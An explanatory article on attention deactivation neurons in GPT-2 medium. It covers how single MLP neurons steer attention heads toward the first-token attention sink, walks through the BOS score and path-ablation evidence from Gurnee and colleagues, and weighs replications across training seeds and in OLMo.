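# Attention deactivation neurons in GPT-2 and their link to the attention sink

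## How a transformer attention head can be switched off

Attention deactivation neurons are single units in a transformer language model that turn off particular attention heads. They make a head attend to the first token of the text, which contributes almost nothing to the head's output, so the output shrinks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) described them in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which studied models built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

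### The parts involved

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. At every token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 medium, the size that matters most here, uses vectors of 1,024 numbers and has 24 layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads and a feed-forward part, called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), with 4,096 neurons. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of one circuit in GPT-2 small, describes the whole model as a short algorithm that starts with the token and position embeddings, then at each layer adds the output of the heads and the output of the MLP. Because layers add to the vector without overwriting it, a head in layer 5 reads a sum that still contains the output of every neuron in layer 4. A layer 4 neuron can affect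 the head only through that sum.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Given the normalised residual stream x, it computes

MLP(x) = W_out GeLU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

and it is easier to see what this means one neuron at a time. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out. The neuron's activation is a = GeLU(w_in · x + b), where b is a learned constant, and its contribution to the residual stream is a times w_out. The GeLU function multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Large positive inputs pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones come out near zero, and there is a shallow dip below zero in between. The input weights therefore decide when the neuron fires. The output weights decide what it writes, and the direction of that write is the same every time; only the amount varies.

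Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Take a destination token d and the source tokens s that it can attend to, which in GPT-2 means d itself and everything before it. With r for the residual stream, the head computes

q_d = W_Q r_d, k_s = W_K r_s, v_s = W_V r_s

A_ds = softmax over s of (q_d · k_s / √d_h)

o_d = W_O Σ_s A_ds v_s

These are the query, keys, values, attention weights and output. The formulas omit bias terms and the normalisation step before each read, and d_h is the width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 medium. A source token whose key points the same way as the query gets a high score. The softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head adds up the value vectors, weighted accordingly, and writes the result through W_O into the residual stream at d. Gurnee and colleagues refer readers to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda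 and colleagues, 2021) for a fuller description of the architecture.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so every weight is positive and the weights add up to one. This is awkward for a head with a narrow job, which should ideally contribute nothing at most positions in a text. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Making all the scores equal gives the plain average of the value vectors, which is rarely zero. The programmer Evan Miller called the softmax's constraint a "deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed", and MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* quotes him approvingly.

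A head's attention weights must sum to one, but the head can still be switched off indirectly because its output also depends on the lengths of the value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality to show that the combined value vector can be no longer than the weighted sum of the individual vectors' lengths. If nearly all the weight falls on a token with a tiny value vector, the head leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

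The first token suits this purpose because it is always present and every later position can attend to it. It is also unusually stable because it cannot attend forward, so no other token updates it through attention, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. If every prompt opens with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the key and value at that position are always the same. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that GPT-2's BOS token has the same ID as its end-of-sequence token.

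In the GPT-2 medium model that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely, the median head has a BOS output vector (the value after multiplication by W_O) 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that the first token's residual stream in Meta's Llama 3 8B is much longer than that of other tokens, while its keys and values are much shorter. In that model, the first token's values therefore become small when the head computes them from the residual stream.

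### How researchers came across it

Well before anyone looked for neurons that control attention heads, researchers had found heads that direct their attention where it has little effect. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, over half of the attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. An even spread would have given that token about 1/64. One head appeared to link direct objects to their verbs, and on words that were not nouns it mostly attended to the separator instead.

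Clark and colleagues found evidence against a rival explanation, that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. If it did, heads at the separator's position should attend broadly over the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to separators. They also measured how sensitive BERT's training loss was to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the sensitivity became very small for attention to the separator. They therefore speculated that attending to the separator was a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing.

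High attention to a separator does not by itself show that a head reads little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of the vectors that BERT's heads add up, and found that the separator contributed little despite its large weights. The weight on a separator was negatively correlated with the length of its transformed vector, with a rank correlation of −0.69.

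GPT-2 uses its first token in a similar way. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and more than 97% in some heads. The paper called this attention "null attention" and excluded it from the rest of the analysis as uninformative.

The usual name for these tokens, attention sinks, comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Xiao, Tian and colleagues wanted models to handle very long conversations while storing keys and values only for the most recent tokens, but the models' predictions became much worse once the opening tokens dropped out of the store. For Llama 2 13B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, lower being better) was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens and 5.40 with the first four tokens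 plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks still gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. According to MIT HAN Lab, the name is borrowed from directed graphs, where a sink is a node that has inflows and no outflows. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first survey of the subject, defines sinks a little more widely, as a small set of specific but uninformative tokens that draw a disproportionate amount of attention. In GPT-2 the sink is usually the first token, but a sink can appear elsewhere and does not have to be a BOS token.

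If the softmax constraint produces sinks, removing it should remove them. Gu and colleagues trained models with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own score and the weights don't have to add up to one. No sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters. Keeping the softmax but giving heads somewhere else to put surplus attention has had more mixed results. Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to placing an extra token whose key and value are all zeros before the text. Xiao and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model this way, and it still relied on several opening tokens. A zero key always scores zero, so a head can direct most of its attention to the extra token only by pushing every other score well below zero. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 have a learned number in each head's softmax for the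 same purpose. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of a similar sink in which some heads moved their surplus attention to it while others kept using the first token. The constraint therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation, but adding a dedicated sink does not reliably stop heads from using the first token.

### A worked example

Suppose a head can attend to BOS and two content tokens. BOS has a value vector of zero, and the three scores, already divided by √d_h, are 2, 1 and 0. Now suppose the BOS score rises by 3 and the other two stay the same.

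| Token | Score before | Weight before | Score after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 2 | 0.665 | 5 | 0.976 |
| Content token A | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Content token B | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.007 |

Before the change, the head's output is 0.245 times the value of A plus 0.090 times the value of B. Afterwards it is 0.018 times the value of A plus 0.007 times the value of B. A's weight is still about 2.7 times B's, because the ratio depends only on the difference between their scores, which has not changed. The output therefore points in the same direction and carries the same information, but it is about one-fourteenth as long because the total weight on content has dropped from 0.335 to 0.024.

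A head is much easier to turn off if it already puts much of its attention on BOS. If the BOS score had started at −2 instead of 2, the same increase of 3 would have lowered the content share from 0.965 to 0.578, a cut of about 40%.

In a real model, the BOS value vector is small but not zero, so a head that attends only to BOS still outputs the same short vector on every prompt. Such a head is "off" in the sense that its output carries no information about the text.

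### Where the push comes from

The increase of 3 is the job that Gurnee and colleagues proposed for certain MLP neurons. Say a neuron in an earlier layer fires with activation a at position d. It adds a times w_out to the residual stream there. When the head reads that position, its query shifts by a W_Q w_out, and so the score for BOS changes by

a (W_Q w_out) · k_BOS / √d_h

For a neuron that is firing, the sign of this number depends only on the model's weights and the fixed BOS key. If it is positive, firing raises the head's attention to BOS and reduces the head's output, which makes the neuron an attention deactivation neuron for that head. If it is negative, firing has the opposite effect, and the neuron is an attention activation neuron for that head. The label applies to a specific neuron and head because each head has its own W_Q, so a neuron that reduces one head's output may have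 little effect on another's. The neuron affects the head only at the position where the neuron fires, so a head can be off at one word and on again at the next.

The worked example omits that a shifted query also changes the attention scores of all the other tokens. Attention to BOS depends on how far its score rises relative to theirs, so a neuron that raised every score equally would have no effect. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons using the BOS score, which is calculated from the model's weights and involves only the BOS key. It can therefore identify candidates but can't show what they do on real text. To test that, they used path ablation, which deletes a neuron's contribution from the input of one head and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged.

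Deactivation neurons are most easily confused with BOS neurons, which fire on the BOS token itself. A BOS neuron writes into the residual stream at the first position, so it adds nothing directly to the query of a later token, whereas a deactivation neuron has to fire at the later position whose query it steers. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 BOS neurons and mention them mainly because it is not obvious why a model would use so many neurons to detect one token.

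Other parts of the model raise the BOS key's baseline score. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this in GPT-2 small to a combination of weights that raises the first position's score by the same amount for every query. In the example above, a constant increase like this could explain why BOS starts at 2, ahead of both content tokens. A deactivation neuron adds the extra 3 only at some tokens.

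## Evidence from weights and ablations in one GPT-2 model

The direct evidence that single neurons can turn off attention heads comes from one trained network, which Gurnee and colleagues call GPT2-medium-a. It is a Stanford replication of GPT-2 medium with about 410 million parameters, so the neuron numbers below don't apply to the weights OpenAI released. Its 24 layers contain 98,304 neurons and 384 attention heads. Theo Horsley of the University of Cambridge led this part of the work.

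### How short the BOS vector is

In the median head, the BOS output vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, or about 5% as long, but it still limits how short the head's output can get. Once the share of attention on other tokens has fallen to about 5%, the BOS vector contributes roughly as much length as they do. Moving more attention to BOS then barely shortens the output, though it still reduces the part that depends on the text.

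The ratio of 19.4 probably overstates how much a typical head's output shrinks when the head turns off. A head that spreads its attention over many tokens averages vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel, so its output is already shorter than a single content vector. The figure is also a median, so half of the heads have a smaller ratio. The paper doesn't list the ratio for individual heads, including those in its ablation experiments.

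### Deriving the BOS score

The model's 98,304 neurons and 384 heads form about 18 million pairs in which the neuron is in an earlier layer than the head. Testing each pair experimentally would be slow, so Gurnee and colleagues used the BOS score to narrow them down.

Leaving out normalisation and scaling for now, a neuron that fires with activation a changes the head's attention score for BOS by

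a (W_Q w_out) · k_BOS

Dropping a leaves the part that is the same for every prompt. Moving W_Q to the other side of the dot product turns (W_Q w_out) · k_BOS into w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS. If w_out is then rescaled to length one, the result is the BOS score of neuron n for this head:

h_n = w_outᵀ W_Qᵀ k_BOS, with w_out of length one

In the formula, W_Qᵀ converts the BOS key, a vector of 64 numbers, into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the same size as the residual stream. Moving the residual stream in that vector's direction raises this head's BOS score fastest. Each head has one such direction, and h_n measures how far the neuron's output points along it.

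A neuron with a positive h_n is a candidate deactivation neuron for that head, and one with a negative h_n is a candidate activation neuron. The effect reverses when the neuron's activation is negative, but GeLU outputs never go below about −0.17, so the reversed effect is small compared with that of a strongly firing neuron.

Some neurons will score above zero by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues compared the real scores with those of random directions (Gaussian vectors rescaled to length one). In 1,024 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given vector. For a single head, the random scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/32 of the largest possible score. Among 18 million random draws, the most extreme would typically lie a little over five standard deviations from zero, or at about a sixth of the maximum. A score well beyond this is very unlikely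 to be due to chance.

The paper plots the two distributions but does not quantify the difference between them, and it sets no cutoff above which a neuron counts as an attention deactivation neuron. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Training shapes both the vectors that neurons write and the directions that heads read, so real neurons could align with a head's BOS direction more than random vectors do without having any special role in controlling the head. Scoring the same neurons against the keys of ordinary tokens would have been a stricter test.

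### From the score to actual attention

The BOS score describes a direction, and several other things determine how much a neuron changes attention. Before a head reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, here σ_d. Gurnee and colleagues folded the learned parameters of this step into the weights and centred the output weights, but the division by σ_d depends on the text and is missing from h_n. If σ_d is treated as fixed, the amount that the neuron adds to the BOS score just before the softmax is

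δ_BOS = a ‖w_out‖ h_n / (8 σ_d)

The 8 is the square root of the head width, 64, and ‖w_out‖ is the original length of the neuron's output vector. Two neurons with the same h_n can therefore have very different effects. Suppose that both score 4 and that σ_d is 2. If one has an output vector of length 1 and reaches an activation of 0.5, it adds 0.125 to the BOS score. If the other has an output vector of length 3 and reaches an activation of 4, it adds 3, as in the earlier worked example. The first raises the odds of attending to BOS by 13%, and the second multiplies them by 20, provided the other tokens' scores stay the same. (All of these inputs are invented.)

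Treating σ_d as fixed is an approximation, because a neuron that writes a large vector can change σ_d and so rescale everything else the head reads. The same paper describes "entropy neurons" in the final layer that work largely through this kind of rescaling. They write large vectors that barely affect the ranking of possible next tokens but make the model's prediction less certain.

The most serious omission is the neuron's effect on the scores of all the other tokens. If δ_s is the amount that the neuron adds to the score of token s, then the odds of attending to BOS change as follows:

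new odds = old odds × exp(δ_BOS) / Σ p_s exp(δ_s)

The sum runs over all tokens except BOS, and p_s is token s's share of the non-BOS attention before the neuron's contribution. For small changes, attention to BOS therefore rises only if the BOS score increases by more than the weighted average increase in the other scores. A neuron that adds 1 to the BOS score and 2 to all the others lowers attention to BOS, but it has the same positive h_n as a neuron that adds 1 to the BOS score alone. Subtracting the average content key from k_BOS before calculating h_n would partly correct this.

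Scores are also hard to compare between heads, because W_Qᵀ k_BOS is longer in some heads than in others, and a head with a long one gives large scores to many neurons. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), which studies a different model, rescales both vectors to length one, so that the score becomes a cosine between −1 and 1. This makes heads comparable but discards the length of W_Qᵀ k_BOS, which affects how strongly a neuron moves the BOS score.

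### The path ablation experiment

To test individual neurons, Gurnee and colleagues removed a neuron's contribution from one head's input at the current position. They measured how the head's attention to BOS and the length of its output vector changed from the original run.

The neuron still fires in the second run, and its output still reaches all the other heads and neurons. Its contributions at earlier positions also stay in place, so the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change. This ties the result closely to the proposed mechanism, in which the neuron changes the query at the position where it fires. The ablation doesn't isolate the query perfectly, though. A head can also attend to the current token, so deleting the neuron's contribution from the head's whole input would have a small additional effect by changing that token's key and value.

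The technique comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, where the sender is an attention head and the receivers can be the queries, keys or values of later heads. That version, called path patching, replaces the sender's output with its output on a different prompt, while the other attention heads keep their original outputs. Gurnee and colleagues instead set the neuron's output to zero.

The measurements cover a random subset of tokens from the second half of the context, because BOS gets a large share of attention near the start of a text even when a head spreads its attention evenly. Such a head gives BOS half of its attention at the second position but less than half a percent at position 256. The measurements therefore don't show how these neurons behave in short prompts.

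Measuring both attention and output length is useful because a neuron could move attention to BOS without shortening the head's output much, if the head's BOS vector were as long as its content vectors. The experiment also avoids most of the limitations of h_n, because it uses the neuron's real activation and the real length of its output vector, and the change in attention reflects changes in the scores of all the tokens.

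### The six neuron-head pairs

The main example is neuron 3594 in layer 4 acting on head 0 in layer 5 (layers are numbered from 0 to 23). Of the 4,096 neurons in layer 4, this one has the highest BOS score for that head. When the neuron's activation was positive, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to BOS and made the head's output vector longer. Gurnee and colleagues call it an attention deactivation neuron because stronger activation increases the head's attention to BOS and shortens its output vector.

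Their appendix adds five more pairs.

| Neuron | Head | Position of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, neuron 3594 | Layer 5, head 0 | One layer before the head |
| Layer 14, neuron 411 | Layer 15, head 8 | One layer before the head |
| Layer 14, neuron 2335 | Layer 15, head 8 | One layer before the head |
| Layer 14, neuron 1625 | Layer 15, head 8 | One layer before the head |
| Layer 19, neuron 2509 | Layer 20, head 4 | One layer before the head |
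| Layer 20, neuron 2114 | Layer 22, head 7 | Two layers before the head |

The caption describes the five extra pairs as examples of both activation and deactivation neurons but doesn't label each one. The heads range from layer 5 to layer 22, so the effect isn't confined to one depth. The pairs cover only four heads, though, because three of the neurons act on head 8 in layer 15.

Unlike the others, the last pair has a whole layer between the neuron and the head. Neuron 2114 can affect head 7 directly or through components in layer 21. Path ablation removes only the direct contribution, so the effect it measures may be larger or smaller than the neuron's total effect on the head.

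The results appear only as plots. The text doesn't give the number of tokens sampled or the average change in attention or output length for any of the six pairs. The evidence therefore supports a claim about the direction of the effect in the main example, but it doesn't establish whether the neuron turns the head off completely or only turns it down a little.

### How far the experiment goes

The causal evidence for the main pair is good. Deleting one vector from the head's input changed its attention and the length of its output vector in the predicted directions, which a correlation between the neuron's activity and attention to BOS could not explain. It is less clear how typical the pair is. Gurnee and colleagues picked the top-scoring neuron in a layer, and they don't explain how they chose the other five. Without ablations on neurons across the whole range of scores, there is no way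 to know how often a high h_n corresponds to a real effect. The paper counts BOS neurons and neurons that recur across training runs, but it doesn't count attention deactivation neurons.

The experiment on entropy neurons in the same paper was more thorough. The team fixed each neuron's activation at a series of values, compared the results with those for 20 random neurons, and measured the effect on the model's loss (its prediction error). For the attention experiment, the team reports no random control neurons and only removed naturally occurring activations. The conclusion that more activation means more attention to BOS comes from comparing tokens on which the neuron fired by different amounts.

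The missing loss measurement matters most for judging whether these neurons are important to the model. The residual stream at each position sums the outputs of hundreds of heads and tens of thousands of neurons, so one head's output could become several times larger without changing the predicted word, either because it was small to begin with or because later layers compensate. Running the rest of the model on the altered output and comparing the predictions would have tested this.

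Setting a contribution to zero can also give later parts of the model unfamiliar input if that contribution isn't normally zero, as *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes for attention heads in GPT-2. The choice of replacement can change the conclusion. In one of that paper's tests on GPT-2 small, corrupting the input to two heads made the model less likely to complete a hyphenated expression with a number, but replacing their outputs with those from another prompt that also contained a number had no effect.

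The problem is probably milder for an MLP neuron. GeLU gives values near zero for clearly negative inputs, so zero is a normal output for a neuron that is usually off. Zero is a less natural comparison for a neuron that is active on most tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found both kinds in GPT2-medium-a but don't report how often the six neurons in this experiment fire.

They also don't describe the text that makes these neurons fire. For other neurons, they ran several hundred automated tests of whether activity followed properties such as capital letters, digits or parts of speech. Similar results for neuron 3594, along with a description of what head 0 in layer 5 normally does, would show whether the neuron fires when the head has nothing useful to contribute, as an off switch should. The ablation shows only that the neuron can reduce the head's output.

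There may be no simple description of what activates these neurons. Gurnee and colleagues class them as "action mechanisms", parts of a model that are better understood by what they do than by what they represent, and compare them to motor neurons. In an appendix to the published version, they add that such features may be hard to interpret because they take internal actions rather than represent external inputs. A deactivation neuron might fire on words that have nothing in common except that a particular attention head isn't needed there. Someone who looked only at those words could easily conclude that the neuron has no clear function.

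### Neurons that act together

According to the same appendix, ablating single neurons can mislead when several similar neurons act together, or when neurons consistently cancel each other out. The softmax makes the first problem worse. Suppose a head would put half of its attention on BOS without the help of three neurons, which fire at once and each add 2 to the BOS score and nothing to the other scores. Attention to BOS is then 99.8%. Deleting one of the three lowers it only to 98.2%, so each neuron looks almost irrelevant when tested alone. Deleting all three returns it to 50%.

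Head 8 in layer 15 is an obvious place to look for combined effects, since three of the tested neurons, all in layer 14, act on it. Gurnee and colleagues report ablations of the individual neurons but no joint ablation. If the three push attention in the same direction on the same tokens, the separate results could greatly understate their combined effect. If one pushes the other way, the separate results could overstate it, because deleting either of two neurons that cancel each other would change the head's attention considerably, even though together they had barely changed it.

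## Whether the neurons recur across training seeds and model families

Six neuron-head pairs in one network could be a quirk of that network. Two models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds start from different random weights, and their neuron numbers don't correspond.

Whether deactivation neurons recur depends on what counts as the same neuron. Neurons in models trained from different seeds could count as the same if they fire on the same inputs, or if they have the same effect, in this case turning off attention heads. Neither implies the other. For example, two seeds might both have a neuron that fires after commas, but only one of those neurons might write in a direction that affects an attention head. Or every seed might have deactivation neurons that fire on quite different words, because the heads they control do different jobs.

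### Neurons that fire on the same inputs

Gurnee and colleagues directly tested whether neurons in different models activate on the same inputs. They ran five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e, on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They excluded padding, line breaks and BOS tokens. For each neuron in model a, they calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in model b, and kept the highest value. They repeated this with models c, d and e.

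With 98,304 candidates in each model, a search like this will find a fairly good match for many neurons, so the maximum means little without a baseline. The team got one by repeating the search with the neurons in each layer of the other model replaced by random mixtures of those neurons. The mixtures carry much the same information as the layer they come from. If individual neurons were nothing special, the best mixture would match about as well as the best neuron. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference between the two, averaged over the four other models:

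ϱ_i = mean over m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_mix(i, j) ]

Here j runs over the neurons of model m in the first term and over the mixtures in the second. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if ϱ_i is above 0.5. If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.85 and the best mixtures average 0.30, its excess correlation is 0.55 and it passes. With the same 0.30 baseline, a neuron whose best matches average 0.75 would fail, even though 0.75 is a strong correlation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists.

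In GPT2-medium-a, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.27%, although the paper also gives 1.23%) pass the test for universality. The share is 4.16% in GPT2-small-a and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from the research group EleutherAI. A neuron that matches well in one seed usually matches well in the others. For universal neurons in GPT2-medium-a, the best match scores on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one. Matching neurons also tend to be at similar depths.

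Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, which would explain why GPT-2 small stands out. I don't think size can be the only reason, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and as many neurons per layer as GPT-2 small, yet its share is close to that of GPT-2 medium.

GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data, in how they encode position and in whether training used dropout (randomly zeroing some values), and any of these differences could matter. The Pythia test compares Pythia seeds only with one another. Different tokenisers make it hard to match neurons between model families, and the paper doesn't attempt it.

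This evidence doesn't settle whether deactivation neurons are universal. In their conclusion, Gurnee and colleagues say that "some universal neurons" control a head's output length, but they give no excess correlation for neuron 3594 or the other five neurons in their ablations. The test could also miss these neurons, because a neuron that turns off a head with a narrow function might fire on most tokens. Universal neurons in these models are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, and the neurons that fire most often tend to have low excess correlations.

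### How stable universal neurons are during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training. The first version of their paper covers five GPT-2 small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens of text. With the cutoff at 0.5, the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% to 5.56% and then 5.71%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because Nandan and colleagues counted matches separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over all four.

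The cutoff affects the share of neurons that pass much more than the training step does. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons pass a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% pass a cutoff of 0.6. The often-repeated figure of 1–5% therefore depends heavily on the cutoff Gurnee and colleagues chose.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was consistently above 90%. Neurons in layers 3 to 5 changed more.

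Nandan and colleagues also set the output of all the universal neurons to zero at once, which greatly increased the model's loss and changed its predictions. The damage was concentrated in the first layer. Zeroing the non-universal neurons had little effect, but the paper is not clear about whether this comparison used all of them or a smaller control group. If it used all of them, GPT-2 small hardly needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The experiment doesn't bear directly on deactivation neurons, because the team didn't measure attention to BOS or the output of any head.

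A more basic doubt is whether single neurons are the right unit to compare. In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues took the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most of what a network does, but they dropped that remark from the published version. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons could almost completely account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. That was about as compact as an explanation built from sparse autoencoder features, which a separately trained network extracts from the model's activations. However, their preferred method for ranking neurons holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a neuron has on where a head attends.

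### Neurons that have the same effect

Each model arranges its residual stream in its own way, so the direction a neuron writes has no meaning in another model. Researchers can still measure each neuron's effect within its own model and compare the overall pattern across seeds, without matching neurons one by one. Gurnee and colleagues did this thoroughly for some roles but not for others.

| Role | Models tested | Evidence |
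|---|---|---|
| Prediction and suppression | GPT2-medium-a to e, and five Pythia models | Output weights compared with the vocabulary |
| Changing the model's certainty (entropy neurons) | GPT2-medium-a and GPT2-small-a | Activations fixed at chosen values |
| Attention deactivation and activation | GPT2-medium-a | BOS scores and six path ablations |

Prediction neurons raise the probability of a set of related next tokens, and suppression neurons lower it. For every neuron in all five medium models, the team multiplied the output weights by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. This gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's score. If a neuron strongly affects a few tokens and has little effect on the rest, the distribution of these effects has a long tail on one side. In all five seeds, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the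 model, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. The results were much the same in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This is good evidence that both roles recur across seeds and model families, but it doesn't show that any particular neuron has a counterpart in another model.

The evidence for entropy neurons is narrower, but it includes interventions in two models of different sizes. In each model, the researchers found a pair of neurons that write in nearly opposite directions, one making predictions less certain and the other more certain.

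Neither the preprint nor the published paper reports BOS scores or ablations for attention deactivation neurons in seeds b to e, GPT-2 small or Pythia. The abstract nevertheless lists deactivating attention heads among several "universal functional roles", a stronger claim than the published evidence supports for this role.

Filling this gap would take fairly little work, since the team already had the other four models. Plotting the scores for all five seeds, as the paper does for prediction neurons, would show whether each model has neurons that score far above chance. Ablating the top-scoring neurons in each model would show whether they turn heads off.

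GPT2-medium-a is probably not the only seed with such neurons, because the other four have the same architecture and training data, and the same softmax constraint applies to their heads. But a model could deactivate heads in other ways, such as through many neurons that each have a small effect, or through earlier attention heads. Measurements are needed to know how much the solution varies.

### The closest replication, in OLMo

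The closest thing to a replication is Gerstner and Schütze's search for the same roles in a different model family. They studied OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 352,256 MLP neurons. They counted a neuron only if the cosine version of its BOS score, described earlier, was above 0.707 or below −0.707.

This cutoff is very strict. OLMo's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and a head's BOS direction is typically about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. The cutoff is 45 times that. Even among the roughly 175 million pairs of a neuron and a later head, random directions would very rarely produce a cosine above 0.1. The cutoff would exclude a neuron with a cosine of 0.3, even though that is far larger than chance would produce and the neuron could have a large effect if it wrote a long vector.

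Only 21 neurons passed, and Gerstner and Schütze classed all of them as deactivation neurons. Seventeen of the 21 are also partition neurons, which raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary and lower that of the rest. This overlap is striking because partition neurons make up just 0.3% of the model. These neurons may mainly change predictions and line up with a head's BOS direction as a side effect, or the same output vector may serve both functions. The weights alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

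The lack of activation neurons may not mean much either, because the sign of the effect is uncertain. OLMo's neurons are gated, which means that each has two vectors of input weights and an activation of

a = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function much like GeLU. In GPT-2, a strong activation is always positive, but in OLMo the Swish output is multiplied by a second factor that can be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. The same neuron could therefore raise a head's attention to BOS on one token and lower it on the next.

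Gerstner and Schütze guessed the usual sign from the cosine between w_gate and w_in. If the two vectors point in exactly the same direction, both factors always have the same sign, so the activation is never negative. If they point in opposite directions, it is never positive, and if they are perpendicular, the cosine gives no information. The cosine has an absolute value above 0.5 in 16 of the 21 neurons, so the guess is reasonable but could be wrong. Neuron 9634 in layer 31, one of the paper's case studies, has a cosine of −0.72 and should mostly have negative activations, yet it often has positive ones. Gerstner and Schütze describe the result of applying the same method to prediction neurons as "not very trustworthy".

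Fourteen of the 21 are what the paper calls depletion neurons, which write roughly the opposite of what they detect. If the guessed signs are right, such a neuron would tend to fire when a head's query points away from BOS, and then push the query back toward BOS. This could plausibly keep the head off by default, but nobody has tested it on these neurons.

Gerstner and Schütze also don't explain how they obtained the BOS key used in the score, which differs between heads and depends on the residual stream at the first position in each layer. They don't say whether they considered only heads in later layers than the neuron, which are the only heads it can affect. OLMo encodes position by rotating queries and keys before comparing them, whereas GPT-2 adds position information at the start. A neuron's effect on the BOS score in OLMo therefore changes with distance from the first token, but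 the paper's formula doesn't include this rotation.

Most importantly, Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations on these neurons. They found that a few neurons in a modern gated model write almost directly along a direction associated with attention to BOS, and this alignment is unlikely to be chance. It is still unknown whether removing one of these neurons would make a head attend elsewhere and increase the norm of its output.

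## Evidence on whether attending to the first token switches a head off

An attention deactivation neuron switches a head off only if the head is idle when it attends to the first token. To count as idle, the head's output must be small, or at least the same whatever the text, and the model must predict about as well without it. Gurnee and colleagues measured the length of the output vector for four heads but not the effect on predictions. The evidence on predictions comes from other teams, who mostly studied other models.

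### Heads that are idle on some text

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call a head dormant on a token if it adds little to the residual stream there, and active if it adds a lot. They first trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which each character normally depends only on the one before it. After a "t", an "e" or a space, however, the next character is a copy of the character before that trigger. The model's single head learned to attend to the preceding character on triggers and to BOS everywhere else. When the team removed the head's output, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions didn't get worse.

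They then found a similar head in Llama 2 7B, head 25 in layer 16. It attends to content in GitHub samples, which are mostly code, and to BOS in Wikipedia samples. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the model's loss on GitHub but barely changed it on Wikipedia. However, the sizes of the changes appear only in a plot, and they chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret. The experiment also compares two kinds of text, whereas a deactivation neuron acts at individual tokens.

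*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that switches on and off from token to token. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. In the paper's example sentence, BOS has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head writes a lot when the previous token is an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

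The Gemma head and the head in the artificial task are both in their model's first layer, where attention runs before any MLP, so no MLP neuron can influence their queries. The switching must come from the token and position information that enters the model. Deactivation neurons are therefore at most one of several ways to turn off a head.

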